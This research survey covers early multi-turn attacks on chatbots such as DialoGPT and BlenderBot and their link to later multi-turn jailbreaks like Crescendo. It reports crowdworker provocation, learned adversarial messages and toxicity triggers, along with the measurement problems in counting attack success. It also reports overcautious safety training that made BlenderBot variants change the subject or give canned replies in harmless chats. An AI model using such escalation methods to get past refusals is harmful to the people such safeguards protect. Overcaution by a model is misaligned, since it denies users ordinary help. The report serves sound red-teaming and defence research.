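# Early multi-turn attacks on dialogue models and what they anticipated about multi-turn jailbreaks

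## Chatbots before and after refusal training, and what counts as a multi-turn attack

A multi-turn attack on a chatbot is an attempt to elicit unwanted output over more than one exchange (one user message and the chatbot's reply). Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tried such attacks on open-domain chatbots, which are built for free conversation on any topic, to provoke offensive talk. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a cautionary case. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) recall in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that adversarial users goaded Tay into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers before Microsoft took it down. Deliberately provoking a model's failures in order to find and fix them is called red teaming.

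From 2024 on, the typical target was instead an assistant that its developers had trained to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets such a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks unfold over several exchanges, and the literature calls both these and the older provocations "multi-turn". How much the two have in common depends on how a chatbot produces its replies, what refusal training changes, and, to a surprising degree, how researchers count.

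### How a dialogue model writes a reply

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. To get a chatbot out of such a model, developers feed it the conversation so far as one long text and let it continue. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, write this down for their own chatbot. Let S be the dialogue history, meaning all earlier messages joined end to end, and let the reply consist of the tokens y₁ to yₖ. Then

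p(reply | S) = p(y₁ | S) × p(y₂ | S, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | S, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The model samples the first token from a distribution that depends on S, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it produces an end marker. The reply becomes part of S for the next exchange. After a few exchanges, about half the messages in the history are the model's own, and they count the same way as the user's in this formula. An attacker cannot edit the model's replies but can choose messages that elicit replies useful to the attack.

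Conversation history can make a chatbot's reply more or less toxic, as an example from *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2023) shows. Chen, Wang and colleagues sent DialoGPT five messages in one conversation, and then the same five separately. The first message asked whether anyone hated "this guy", and DialoGPT answered that he was not a good fit for the team. The second asked why Donald Trump "does this". Within the conversation, DialoGPT replied that he was not a good coach, continuing the sporting theme from its own first reply. When sent the message on its own, it replied that he was a narcissist. The history made this reply less toxic, with a score of 0.175 against 0.450 on the 0-to-1 scale of Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. By the fifth message, the score had risen to 0.666, above the 0.5 at which Chen and colleagues call a sentence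 toxic.

### DialoGPT, BlenderBot and Dialogue-Prompted Gopher

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained DialoGPT on Reddit threads from 2005 to 2017. They treated each thread as a tree of replies and used each path from the root to a final reply as one training conversation, which gave them 147 million conversations after filtering. They removed conversations whose reply matched a blocklist of offensive phrases, along with many forums likely to contain offensive content. Filtering like this removes bad examples but doesn't add examples of how to answer a provocation. The researchers withheld the code that generates the text because of "occasional toxic outputs", and they warned that DialoGPT might express agreement with unethical or offensive statements.

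Facebook's BlenderBot had a second stage of training. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, first trained it to predict 1.5 billion Reddit comments from the threads above them. They then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further, on four much smaller collections of conversations between crowdworkers, about 460,000 messages in all. These conversations were meant to teach personality, empathy and knowledge, and the blending of the three. The crowdworkers had explicit instructions not to use toxic language. To see what this did for safety, Roller and colleagues gave the smallest version of the model (90 million parameters) two kinds of history to reply to, Reddit threads and the polite get-to-know-you chats of a collection named ConvAI2, and ran a safety classifier over the replies. It flagged the following shares as unsafe:

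| Who replied | After Reddit threads | After ConvAI2 chats |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the conversation history still mattered. The bottom row holds the model fixed and varies only the history, and it shows that the fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies about six times as often after Reddit threads as after polite chat. Roller and colleagues attributed this kind of weakness to the tendency of generative models to copy their context, and concluded that cleaner training data alone would leave them open to provocation by unsafe users. Developers could also screen the conversation with a classifier and substitute a canned reply when it flagged something, as Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) did in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*.

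DeepMind's Gopher was far larger, at 280 billion parameters, but it was trained on web pages, books, news and code and wasn't built for conversation. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that when given only a question, Gopher continued it with something like a blog post or a list of further questions. Rae and colleagues turned it into a chatbot, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher (DPG), by placing a written prompt before the conversation that described a polite conversationalist able to opt out of certain questions. They also fine-tuned a version on dialogue, but in 1,400 ratings people preferred its replies to DPG's exactly half the time, so prompting worked as well as fine-tuning by that measure. The prompt was only text at the start of the dialogue history, with no special control over what came after, and Rae and colleagues stress that DPG is "still just a language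 model".

The three targets also differ in how much history they can use. Gopher's training used a window of 2,048 tokens, while BlenderBot's used 128. Roller and colleagues settled on a minimum reply length of 20 tokens for BlenderBot, and three exchanges of 20-token messages nearly fill its window, so a long build-up would not help an attacker. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming, says of later attacks that a model with a short context window, or one that keeps no history, is inherently harder to attack by gradual steps. If a gradual attack on BlenderBot failed, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model behaves well.

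### What refusal training adds

None of the three had refusal training, though DPG's prompt gave it some freedom to decline. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which developers fine-tune an already trained model on harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the common methods are this kind of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare candidate replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In a typical refusal, the model says it will not help and gives a reason.

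Refusal training leaves the formula for a reply unchanged but shifts probability, so that when the history contains a harmful request, most of the probability falls on tokens that begin a refusal. The refusal therefore depends on the dialogue history, like any other reply, and on cues in the wording. Xue and colleagues find that models learn harmless cues along with the harmful ones, which is why they sometimes turn down innocent questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that RLHF and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training against written principles) have made models substantially more robust to harmful requests but have also led to some exaggerated refusals.

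How well refusal holds varies with the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not rest on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by small edits. No method met all three goals, and Nguyen and colleagues advise against treating any of them as a solved defence.

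Refusal training changes what an attack measures. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. DialoGPT had hardly any such gap, so an attack on it measured how readily a conversation could lead a model trained on Reddit to imitate the offensive text found there. An attack on a modern assistant tests whether a trained refusal gives way, usually to get an answer to a particular harmful request.

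### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

To use a harmless example in place of a harmful request, suppose developers have trained a library's chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel.

A user might chat with it about opening hours and the author's other books for four exchanges, then send a message prepared in advance that asks for the murderer's name under some pretext. Only the fifth message in this conversation is adversarial, and the question is whether it works better there than it would as the first message.

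The user can also open twenty fresh chats and ask for the name outright in each, hoping that one will answer. Chatbots commonly sample tokens at random from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get nineteen refusals and one answer. These are independent tries with no shared history, though a user can get much the same effect by repeating the question within one chat.

Gradual escalation differs from both because each message is a small step from the chatbot's previous reply. For example, the user asks which characters had a motive, picks the second name from the chatbot's list and asks where that person was on the night, asks whether the alibi fits the chapter with the stopped clock, and finally asks for a summary of the last scene. Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues introduced, works this way. It opens with a general question and then keeps referring back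 to the model's answers.

In practice the three overlap. When a model rejected a question during their manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues usually edited it and sent it again, with up to four attempts per task, so their gradual escalation included repeated tries. *PsychoPass* (2026) limits an automated Crescendo to eight exchanges and two such edits after a rejection. Attacks by hand are even less tidy. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) let up to three red teamers try each harmful request, for 30 minutes each, with no limit on the length of the conversation. About 92% of the successes on their main benchmark took more than one exchange, but that figure reflects how people like to work and doesn't show whether one exchange would have been enough.

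### The counting problem

Suppose each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others. A conversation of n exchanges then contains at least one failure with probability 1−(1−p)^n. For p = 10% and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.59, or 41%. A researcher who finds offensive replies to 10% of single messages and in 41% of five-exchange conversations has therefore found no effect of conversation beyond that of having more replies.

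More tries can greatly inflate the measured success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines a measure that counts a prompt as successful if any of 392 sampled replies succeeds. Under this measure, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of being counted as successful.

Real replies are not independent and real requests are not equally hard, so the formula is only a reference point. If half of all requests have p = 20% and the other half never succeed, the average is still 10%, but the share that succeeds at least once in five tries is 34%, not 41%. A conversation-level success rate can therefore be lower than the formula predicts even when context helps the attack. A more informative test compares how often a message succeeds late in a conversation with how often the same message succeeds when sent alone, with many trials of each.

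The DialoGPT example from Chen and colleagues shows why "many times" matters. Each of the five messages drew a harmless reply when sent alone, but the fifth drew a toxic one in conversation. If each message sent alone had a 10% chance of drawing a toxic reply, a single test of all five would still produce only harmless replies 59% of the time. The talk of coaches makes it fairly clear that the history changed what DialoGPT said, but with only one run of each test, the toxicity of the last reply could still be chance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes the corresponding control for assistants, sending 50 harmful requests repeatedly in their original wording to see what repetition achieves without any jailbreak.

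The attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful, has the same problem, because an "attempt" can be a single reply, a whole conversation, or several tries at one goal. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) normally counts each conversation as one attempt, but it also defines one rate that allows N conversations per harmful request and another that counts each exchange as an attempt. These choices can determine which attack looks best. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) held five multi-turn attacks to the same limits on exchanges, retries and sampled strategies, and some lost much of their advantage. The researchers concluded that success rates partly measure how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

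Even the length of a conversation needs converting. In the DialoGPT formula for a whole conversation, a "turn" is a single message. Chen and colleagues reprint that formula with a turn redefined as a query and its response, so the same symbol covers twice as much. The other papers divide along the same line:

| Source | Length as reported | In exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 14 turns | 7 |
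| Perez and colleagues | up to 16 turns | up to 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 turns | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 2,912 user prompts in 537 conversations | 5.4 on average |
| *PsychoPass* | up to 8 turns | up to 8 |

The 14-turn conversations of 2020 were therefore shorter than the 8-turn limit of 2026. From here on, this report gives all lengths in exchanges and states what counts as one attempt for each success rate.

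Modern assistants, like early chatbots, condition each reply on the dialogue history, so some of what researchers learned by provoking early chatbots should still apply. But those chatbots put up almost no resistance, so it is unclear which of the findings hold for models that refuse.

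## Human adversaries in conversation with BlenderBot and DialoGPT

Facebook's researchers had people attack a classifier before they had people attack a chatbot. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but that an offensive-language classifier would mark as safe. The researchers defined an offensive message as one that was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online", and Facebook's researchers kept this definition in their later work on chatbots.

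### Fooling a classifier

Each worker could earn up to five points and had two tries at each. After every round the researchers retrained the classifier on the offensive messages it had missed, and the next workers had to get past the new version as well as the original. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 1.6 in the third. Profanity appeared in about 18% of the offensive messages that workers wrote without a classifier to get past, but in fewer than 3% of those that got past one. Successful attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

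In those three rounds, every message stood alone. In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a friendly chat between two people and asked them to continue it offensively, while the classifier still scored only the new message. The average score rose again, to 2.89, because workers could now write messages that were offensive only as replies. For example, when a speaker mentioned loving to read, one worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count.

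The researchers then trained new classifiers on such replies, mixed with nine times as many harmless ones, with and without the preceding conversation as input. They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags). The best design, which marked where the earlier conversation ended and the new message began, scored 59.0 without the conversation and 66.4 with it. The same network without that marking gained only 3.7 points, and a simple classifier that averages word vectors dropped from 37.1 to 23.6. The scores are averages over five training runs with a standard deviation of about two points, so the 7.4-point gain looks real. But the experiment only tested detection. Both speakers in the original chats were people, so it couldn't show whether a conversation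 makes a chatbot more likely to offend.

### Seven exchanges with a hostile user

Xu and colleagues applied the attack to chatbots in 2020 and presented the work at a conference the next year as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). They told crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot for 14 messages while goading it into unsafe replies. The worker wrote first, then marked each reply safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would object to it. Three other workers later checked the labels. Most of the bots were versions of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, some with added safety measures, and DialoGPT supplied a small share of the replies. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. Xu and colleagues released it, and Perez and colleagues later used it to judge the replies of DeepMind's Gopher.

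About a quarter of the bots' replies were labeled offensive. A breakdown by bot in the paper's appendix puts the figure at 24% of 38,904 replies. The overall totals suggest a slightly higher rate. About 40% of all messages were labeled offensive, and a third of those came from the bots, so about 27% of the bots' replies were offensive if every exchange was complete and the bots therefore wrote half of the messages. The appendix figure is lower because the bots' share of the offensive messages was nearer 30% than a third.

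The bots look far worse when failures are counted by conversation, since workers got at least one offensive reply in 79% of conversations. But if seven replies each had an independent 24% chance of being offensive, 85% of conversations would contain at least one. Some bots were much more robust than others, and using each bot's own failure rate lowers the prediction to 78%. The 79% figure is therefore about what seven independent tries would produce, and isn't evidence that earlier turns made later replies more likely to be offensive.

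### Which tactics worked, and when

The bots replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of the inoffensive ones. Often a bot's reply was offensive simply because it agreed with an offensive message. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) tested several chatbots with 510 disparaging statements about social groups. More than half of DialoGPT's replies opened with a stock Reddit phrase questioning why the user was being downvoted, then agreed with the statement. BlenderBot's replies were less predictable. In one example, it strongly agreed with a statement but mildly disagreed with a slightly reworded version.

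Without guidance, many workers tried profanity first. Existing classifiers already caught profanity, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. The workers' messages then became less offensive and the bots' replies more so. The odds of an offensive reply doubled according to the workers' own labels, but rose only by about a fifth according to those of the independent checkers. This result can be consistent with the finding that offensive messages drew more offensive replies, because the instructions changed whole conversations and an open question may lead to an offensive reply only a few messages later.

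Workers also got better at the task as they completed more conversations, and those who returned to do more had done better than average in their first one.

Unsafe replies also became more likely as a conversation went on. Xu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the bot, the instructions and the worker's experience, and found that the odds of an unsafe reply grew by about 15% with each message. If a bot's first reply had a 10% chance of being unsafe, its seventh would have a chance of about 37%. The researchers think that workers were learning the particular bot's weaknesses and settling on what worked.

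That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. The workers' own messages also grew more offensive as conversations went on, and the regression for the bots' replies didn't control for this. The accumulated history might also have made the bots' replies more offensive, though BlenderBot's short context window would have limited this effect to recent messages. Nobody sent the same late messages without the conversation before them, so the rise shows that persistent attackers did better late in a conversation, but not why.

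### GPT-2, DialoGPT and BlenderBot on the same attacks

Rates from live attacks are hard to compare across bots because different workers, with different amounts of practice, attacked each one. Xu and colleagues therefore set aside 180 attack conversations, cut each one off, and had every model write the next reply. Human raters judged whether each reply was acceptable. The models included GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages and not built for chat. In the 2021 tests, they also ran the same 180 histories through three automatic tools: a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and Perspective API.

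| Model | Replies that raters rejected | Replies that at least one tool flagged | Offensive replies in live attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.6% | 36.1% | not attacked live |
| DialoGPT (replies of 20 tokens or more) | 38.3% | 19.4% | 46.6% |
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | 45.0% | 23.3% | 29.4% |

With 180 replies per model, each figure in the first column could be off by about seven points either way, so the raters' judgements don't establish a ranking. DialoGPT without the minimum length did worse, at 47.2%. The test may also have been hardest on BlenderBot. All 180 conversations came from attacks on six bots built on BlenderBot, so GPT-2 and DialoGPT received messages that workers had adapted to those bots' weaknesses. In the live attacks DialoGPT did much worse than BlenderBot, though Xu and colleagues warn against relying on those figures because the workers' skill changed.

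It is safer to conclude that all three models gave an unacceptable reply about two times in five, and that fine-tuning BlenderBot on polite conversation didn't protect it. Raters rejected 45.0% of its replies to the attack histories and 42.8% of the replies from the same model trained only on Reddit, although the fine-tuning had clearly helped in friendly chat.

The automatic tools gave rather different results, with GPT-2 far behind the other two. They also missed most of the unsafe messages in a set of 500 from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection. The safety classifier found 49% of them, Perspective API 35% and the word list 7%, according to *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. Chen and colleagues used Perspective API to score DialoGPT, so a low score there is weak evidence that a reply was harmless.

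### A classifier on top, or safety baked in

Xu and colleagues tested two main ways of making BlenderBot harder to provoke. The simpler one leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a classifier that checks both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either, the system replaces the draft with a canned reply or a change of subject. The canned reply apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for sharing. The change of subject proposes talking about one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. The replacement stays in the dialogue history as the conversation continues.

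Because this approach depends on the classifier, the researchers trained one on the attack conversations themselves. It reached an F1 of 80.8 on held-out attacks, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier without this training. A version trained and tested on single messages, without the preceding conversation, still scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from training on real attacks and only a little from including the conversation history.

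Baked-in safety puts the same behaviour into the chatbot:

1. Before training, a safety classifier goes through the training conversations, each of which consists of a history and the reply that the model should learn.
2. Where it flags the last message of the history or the reply, the developers keep the history but replace the reply with a canned one or a change of subject.
3. They train the chatbot on the altered and unaltered examples together, with a weight that sets how often it sees the altered ones.
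4. The finished chatbot runs without a classifier.

Because the offensive histories stay in the training data, the model gets the examples of how to answer a provocation that filtering doesn't supply.

For engagingness, other crowdworkers compared pairs of ordinary conversations and said which bot they would rather talk to at length.

| System | Rejected replies on the 180 attack histories | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
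|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 45.0% | – | – |
| With a general safety classifier | 12.8% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With the classifier trained on attacks | 5.6% | 47% | 0.3% |
| With that classifier and one for sensitive topics | 3.4% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked-in changes of subject | 24.4% | 46% | 0.0% |

None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from an even split. People did prefer plain BlenderBot to the version with baked-in canned replies, 60% to 40%, presumably because canned replies give them less to talk about than a random new topic does. A classifier for sensitive topics such as politics, religion and medical advice also lost when used alone, 63% to 37%. The loss disappeared when the researchers combined it with the general safety classifier, although the bot changed the subject just as often, and they could not explain why.

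Both results slightly overstate how well the defence works. The classifier trained on attacks was tested on conversations from the same collection, in which the same sort of workers attacked the same family of bots. In ordinary chat, it stepped in so rarely that the people comparing the two systems were mostly comparing BlenderBot with itself. The engagingness test also didn't measure how much the classifier hinders someone who wants to discuss a difficult subject in good faith. Some attacks still succeeded. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot with the attack-trained classifier answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

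### How close this came to refusal training

Baked-in safety works much like supervised refusal training, except that the model learns to give a canned reply or change the subject instead of refusing. In both cases the behaviour is part of the model, so someone who downloads it can't remove that behaviour just by deleting a filter.

Both methods can also make a model too cautious. At the lowest weight on altered examples, BlenderBot changed the subject after 0.2% of Reddit histories, and a classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. At the highest weight, it changed the subject after 66.1% of histories, and the classifier flagged 0.9% of replies. A version trained this way from scratch changed the subject after 97% of Reddit histories, yet raters still rejected 32% of its replies to the attack conversations. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of offensive language found on Reddit,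 which much of the workers' writing didn't resemble.

The differences are at least as important. Offensive talk triggered baked-in safety, so a polite request for dangerous instructions would probably not have triggered it. The replacement reply was one fixed sentence or a random topic, with no refusal or reason given. The model learned it by imitation, without the comparisons between candidate replies that RLHF uses. The attackers' task also differed, because any offensive reply counted as a success. A worker who ran into a change of subject could try another provocation, whereas someone jailbreaking a modern assistant usually wants the answer to one particular request and has to get back to it.

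Still, some of the chatbots that people attacked in 2020 did have safety defenses. Workers drew offensive replies from the baked-in version 19% of the time in live conversation, compared with 29% for plain BlenderBot and 10% for BlenderBot with the general safety classifier. The warning about the workers' changing skill applies here too, but the order of the three systems matches the raters' ordering.

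### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta (formerly Facebook) put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Its predecessor had used baked-in safety, but Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, returned to a separate classifier because earlier results had favoured it. They trained the classifier on data that included Build it Break it Fix it and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The system checked each user message with this classifier and a list of keywords, and changed the subject if either flagged it. It had canned messages for signs of self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. Otherwise the model wrote a reply, which went through the same checks before the user saw it. Users could report unsafe replies that passed these checks. The developers also trained the model on conversations in which a speaker recovers gracefully after saying something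 unsafe.

Tests without the outer layer suggest why they wanted it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had the lowest share of flagged replies after friendly messages, ordinary tweets and plainly offensive messages. After adversarial conversations, however, automatic tools flagged 27.8% of its replies, compared with 16.1% for the original BlenderBot, which was smaller and less broadly trained.

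*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the bot's first months of public use, averaging 11 or 12 exchanges. It counted a conversation as adversarial if the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that threshold. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies inappropriate in those conversations and 0.6% in the rest. The rate in the 2020 data was far higher, at a quarter of replies, but probably few of the public users were as determined as workers hired to break the bot. The classifier's F1 was 51 on labelled messages from the website, compared with 80 on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since any unsafe reply on the website was by definition one that the classifier had already missed.

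For the successor, BlenderBot 3x, the same team returned to baked-in safety and ran into overcaution again. They trained a smaller model, with three billion parameters, to answer unsafe conversation histories with a single canned reply. It gave that reply so often that the share of its replies rated good by a model of human preferences fell from 90% to 40%. Varying the canned reply and naming the topic in it brought the share back to 88%. To recover the rest, the researchers also trained the model not to give canned replies in harmless conversations. On the most adversarial histories, the share of safe replies rose from 60% to more than 99%, although the classifier that judged them had also selected the unsafe training examples.

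## One adversarial message inside an ongoing conversation

The crowdworkers who attacked BlenderBot could follow each reply with a new provocation, so their growing success within a conversation may have come from practice rather than from the dialogue history. Two automated attacks from 2021 and 2022 used only one adversarial message per conversation. Unlike in a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker does nothing in the earlier exchanges to prepare for that message, though it usually fits what came before.

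### A learned message to BlenderBot

In *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, Yu and Sagae (2021) argued that crowdworkers find only superficial problems because they rely on hate speech and controversial statements. Yu and Sagae wanted messages that fit the conversation, look acceptable and still make BlenderBot reply unsafely.

They had BlenderBot, in a version with 365 million parameters, write the attacks on itself. The model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers learned only a small set of internal values, which the model processes as if they came before the conversation and which steer what it writes. Training repeated three steps:

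1. BlenderBot reads three earlier messages and, steered by the learned values, writes the user's next message.
2. The ordinary BlenderBot, without the learned values, replies to that message.
3. A safety classifier scores the reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the values so that messages with a high reward become more likely.

The three earlier messages came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, so the attacker did not choose them. There were only three because BlenderBot accepts at most 128 tokens, far fewer than a modern assistant does.

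The reward for a message rises with the classifier's score for how unsafe BlenderBot's reply is, and two penalties reduce it. The first grows as the message departs from what BlenderBot would have written without the learned values, which keeps the message fluent and on topic. The second grows with the classifier's score for how unsafe the message itself is, at a fifth of the weight given to the reply. Without the second penalty, the attacker could earn a high reward just by being offensive, since offensive messages tend to draw offensive replies.

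Training took less than two hours on one graphics card. For each version of the attacker, three native English speakers then rated about 150 messages and the replies to them. Each reply counted as one attempt.

| Who wrote the user's message | Unsafe replies (raters) | Unsafe messages (raters) | Average unsafe probability of messages (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without training | 9.21% | 16.45% | 23.64% |
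| Trained without the penalty on unsafe messages | 22.37% | 23.68% | 49.30% |
| Trained with that penalty | 26.32% | 17.11% | 39.48% |

With the penalty, the share of unsafe replies nearly tripled, from about 14 in 150 to about 40, far more than chance would explain. Raters judged the attacking messages unsafe hardly more often than the ones BlenderBot wrote without training. The classifier's scores, though, were clearly worse than the baseline, which deserves some weight because training had pushed the attacker towards messages that this same classifier would score as safe. The gap between the two trained versions, for both replies and messages, is small enough that it could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

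Yu and Sagae contrast their result with the crowdworkers' attacks, in which 12.9% of inoffensive messages drew offensive replies. A fair comparison needs the rate of unsafe replies after safe messages, but they give only the overall rates. If every unsafe message drew an unsafe reply, about 14 of the 40 unsafe replies followed safe messages, a rate of 11%. If unsafe messages drew unsafe replies about a third of the time, as they did for the crowdworkers, the rate was about 25%. So the learned attack probably did better than the crowdworkers on this measure, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

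Some of the attacker's topics may have come from the conversation history. In one example, the user had asked about Donald Trump, and the bot had suggested talking about Barbie instead. The learned message was a garbled remark about Trump and the Republicans, and BlenderBot replied by insulting Trump.

The researchers also trained an attacker to make BlenderBot contradict itself. This attack necessarily depended on the conversation history, because a reply can only contradict something said earlier. Raters found contradictions in 28.14% of replies, up from 12.56%, but only when the attacker had trained on the conversations used in the test. Training on other conversations, in which people had written both sides, barely raised the classifier's score.

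With longer training on the safety task, the reward kept rising, but the messages became less varied and began to share stock openings such as "They should". Yu and Sagae suggest that more training might uncover messages that work regardless of the conversation, which an attacker could use without needing the history.

### One toxic message to DialoGPT

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) ran 100 conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, one of which played the attacker. Each conversation had five exchanges, or ten messages. Half began with a sentence on a neutral topic and half with a Reddit sentence on a more sensitive one. The attack was the attacker's second message, which the researchers call the third turn. All the attacker's other messages were ordinary DialoGPT output.

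To choose the attacking message, the attacker generated ten candidates that continued the conversation and scored their toxicity with three classifiers. The researchers compared three rules for picking one. The scores below are averages from Perspective API:

| Candidate sent | Toxicity of the message | Toxicity of DialoGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The most toxic | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| The least toxic of those above the threshold for "toxic" | 0.39 | 0.15 |
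| The least toxic | 0.10 | 0.11 |

More toxic messages drew more toxic replies, as they had for the crowdworkers. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies to the most toxic messages to be toxic. Each conversation counted as one attempt, judged only by the reply directly after the attack. The researchers also attacked DialoGPT by hand and succeeded in 10% of cases.

The attack worked as well in conversations that began from neutral topics as in those that began from Reddit, and by some measures it worked better. In one conversation, the two bots had just been praising cats when the attacker sent the phrase "letter of disapproval", and DialoGPT replied that it hated cats. A reply counted as "toxic" could be as mild as this one.

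Making the message fit the conversation doesn't seem to have made the attack more effective either. In a comparison, raters found that an older method, which sends a nonsensical string of words chosen without regard to the conversation, succeeded about as often, at around 20%. The coherent messages were harder to notice, however.

A toxic reply could plausibly make later replies worse. Each conversation continued for three more exchanges after the attack, but Mehrabi and colleagues report toxicity only for the reply immediately after the attacking message, so it is unknown whether DialoGPT stayed toxic or returned to ordinary chat.

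### Replies that are unsafe only in context

If a user writes "You are totally a troll" and the chatbot answers "Aren't you?", the reply insults the user, though the same words would be harmless by themselves. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call replies that are unsafe only in context "context-sensitive unsafe." To study them, they built DiaSafety, a dataset of about 11,500 message-reply pairs, most from Reddit and the rest from existing datasets and chatbots. The unsafe replies insult the user, ignore signs of a mental health crisis, give medical advice without qualifications, agree with toxic statements or express bias against a social group.

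Existing classifiers did badly on these pairs. When Perspective API received only the reply, it detected 6% of the unsafe pairs. Its F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, was 40.8, below the 50.8 for random labels. This is partly because Sun and colleagues had removed replies that looked unsafe on their own. But Perspective API reached only 58.3 even when it also received the user's message. The classifier that Xu and colleagues had trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which was designed to read the conversation, reached 66.5.

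Detection is possible with suitable training. A set of classifiers trained on DiaSafety reached 85.7 on the same task. On the harder task of also naming the kind of problem, they scored 84.0 with the user's message and 70.6 without it. Including the message raised F1 for insults from 63.0 to 85.2, but it made little difference for medical advice, which a classifier can often recognise from the reply alone.

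Given these results, the average Perspective API scores for the attacks on DialoGPT probably miss some replies that merely agreed with a toxic message, because the API scored replies without the conversation. The human raters judged whole conversations, so they were better placed to notice such replies. Yu and Sagae used a classifier that takes the preceding messages as input, so the attacker could at least earn a reward for these replies.

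BlenderBot was particularly prone to agreeing with toxic messages. Sun and colleagues gave several chatbots the messages from part of DiaSafety and generated ten replies to each. Averaged over the different kinds of problem, the middle-sized BlenderBot replied unsafely 13.7% of the time and the middle-sized DialoGPT 27.9%. But BlenderBot agreed with toxic messages in 45.0% of its replies, compared with 32.0% for DialoGPT. The researchers suspect this is because BlenderBot was trained to show empathy.

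In DiaSafety, context determines whether a reply counts as unsafe, whereas gradual escalation relies on earlier messages making an unsafe reply more likely. Even if a chatbot were equally likely to write "I think so" after any statement, the reply would be harmless after one statement and offensive after another. DiaSafety also can't show the effect of a longer history, because its context is always a single message. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect longer conversations to matter more.

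### Whether the attacks needed the conversation

The best evidence on how much a message can do without any history comes from the crowdworkers' own attacks. In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) noticed that many messages in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue had little to do with the conversation around them. They sent 38,472 of the workers' messages, each on its own, to BlenderBot, DialoGPT and a third open-domain chatbot, Plato-2, and sampled ten replies per message from each model.

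For 14,302 of the messages (37%), each of the three chatbots gave unsafe replies at least half the time. This figure may be too high, because a reply counted as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. A manual check of 100 pairs from the dataset the researchers later built found that the safety judgement was right 86% of the time. Still, a large share of these messages evidently worked without any build-up.

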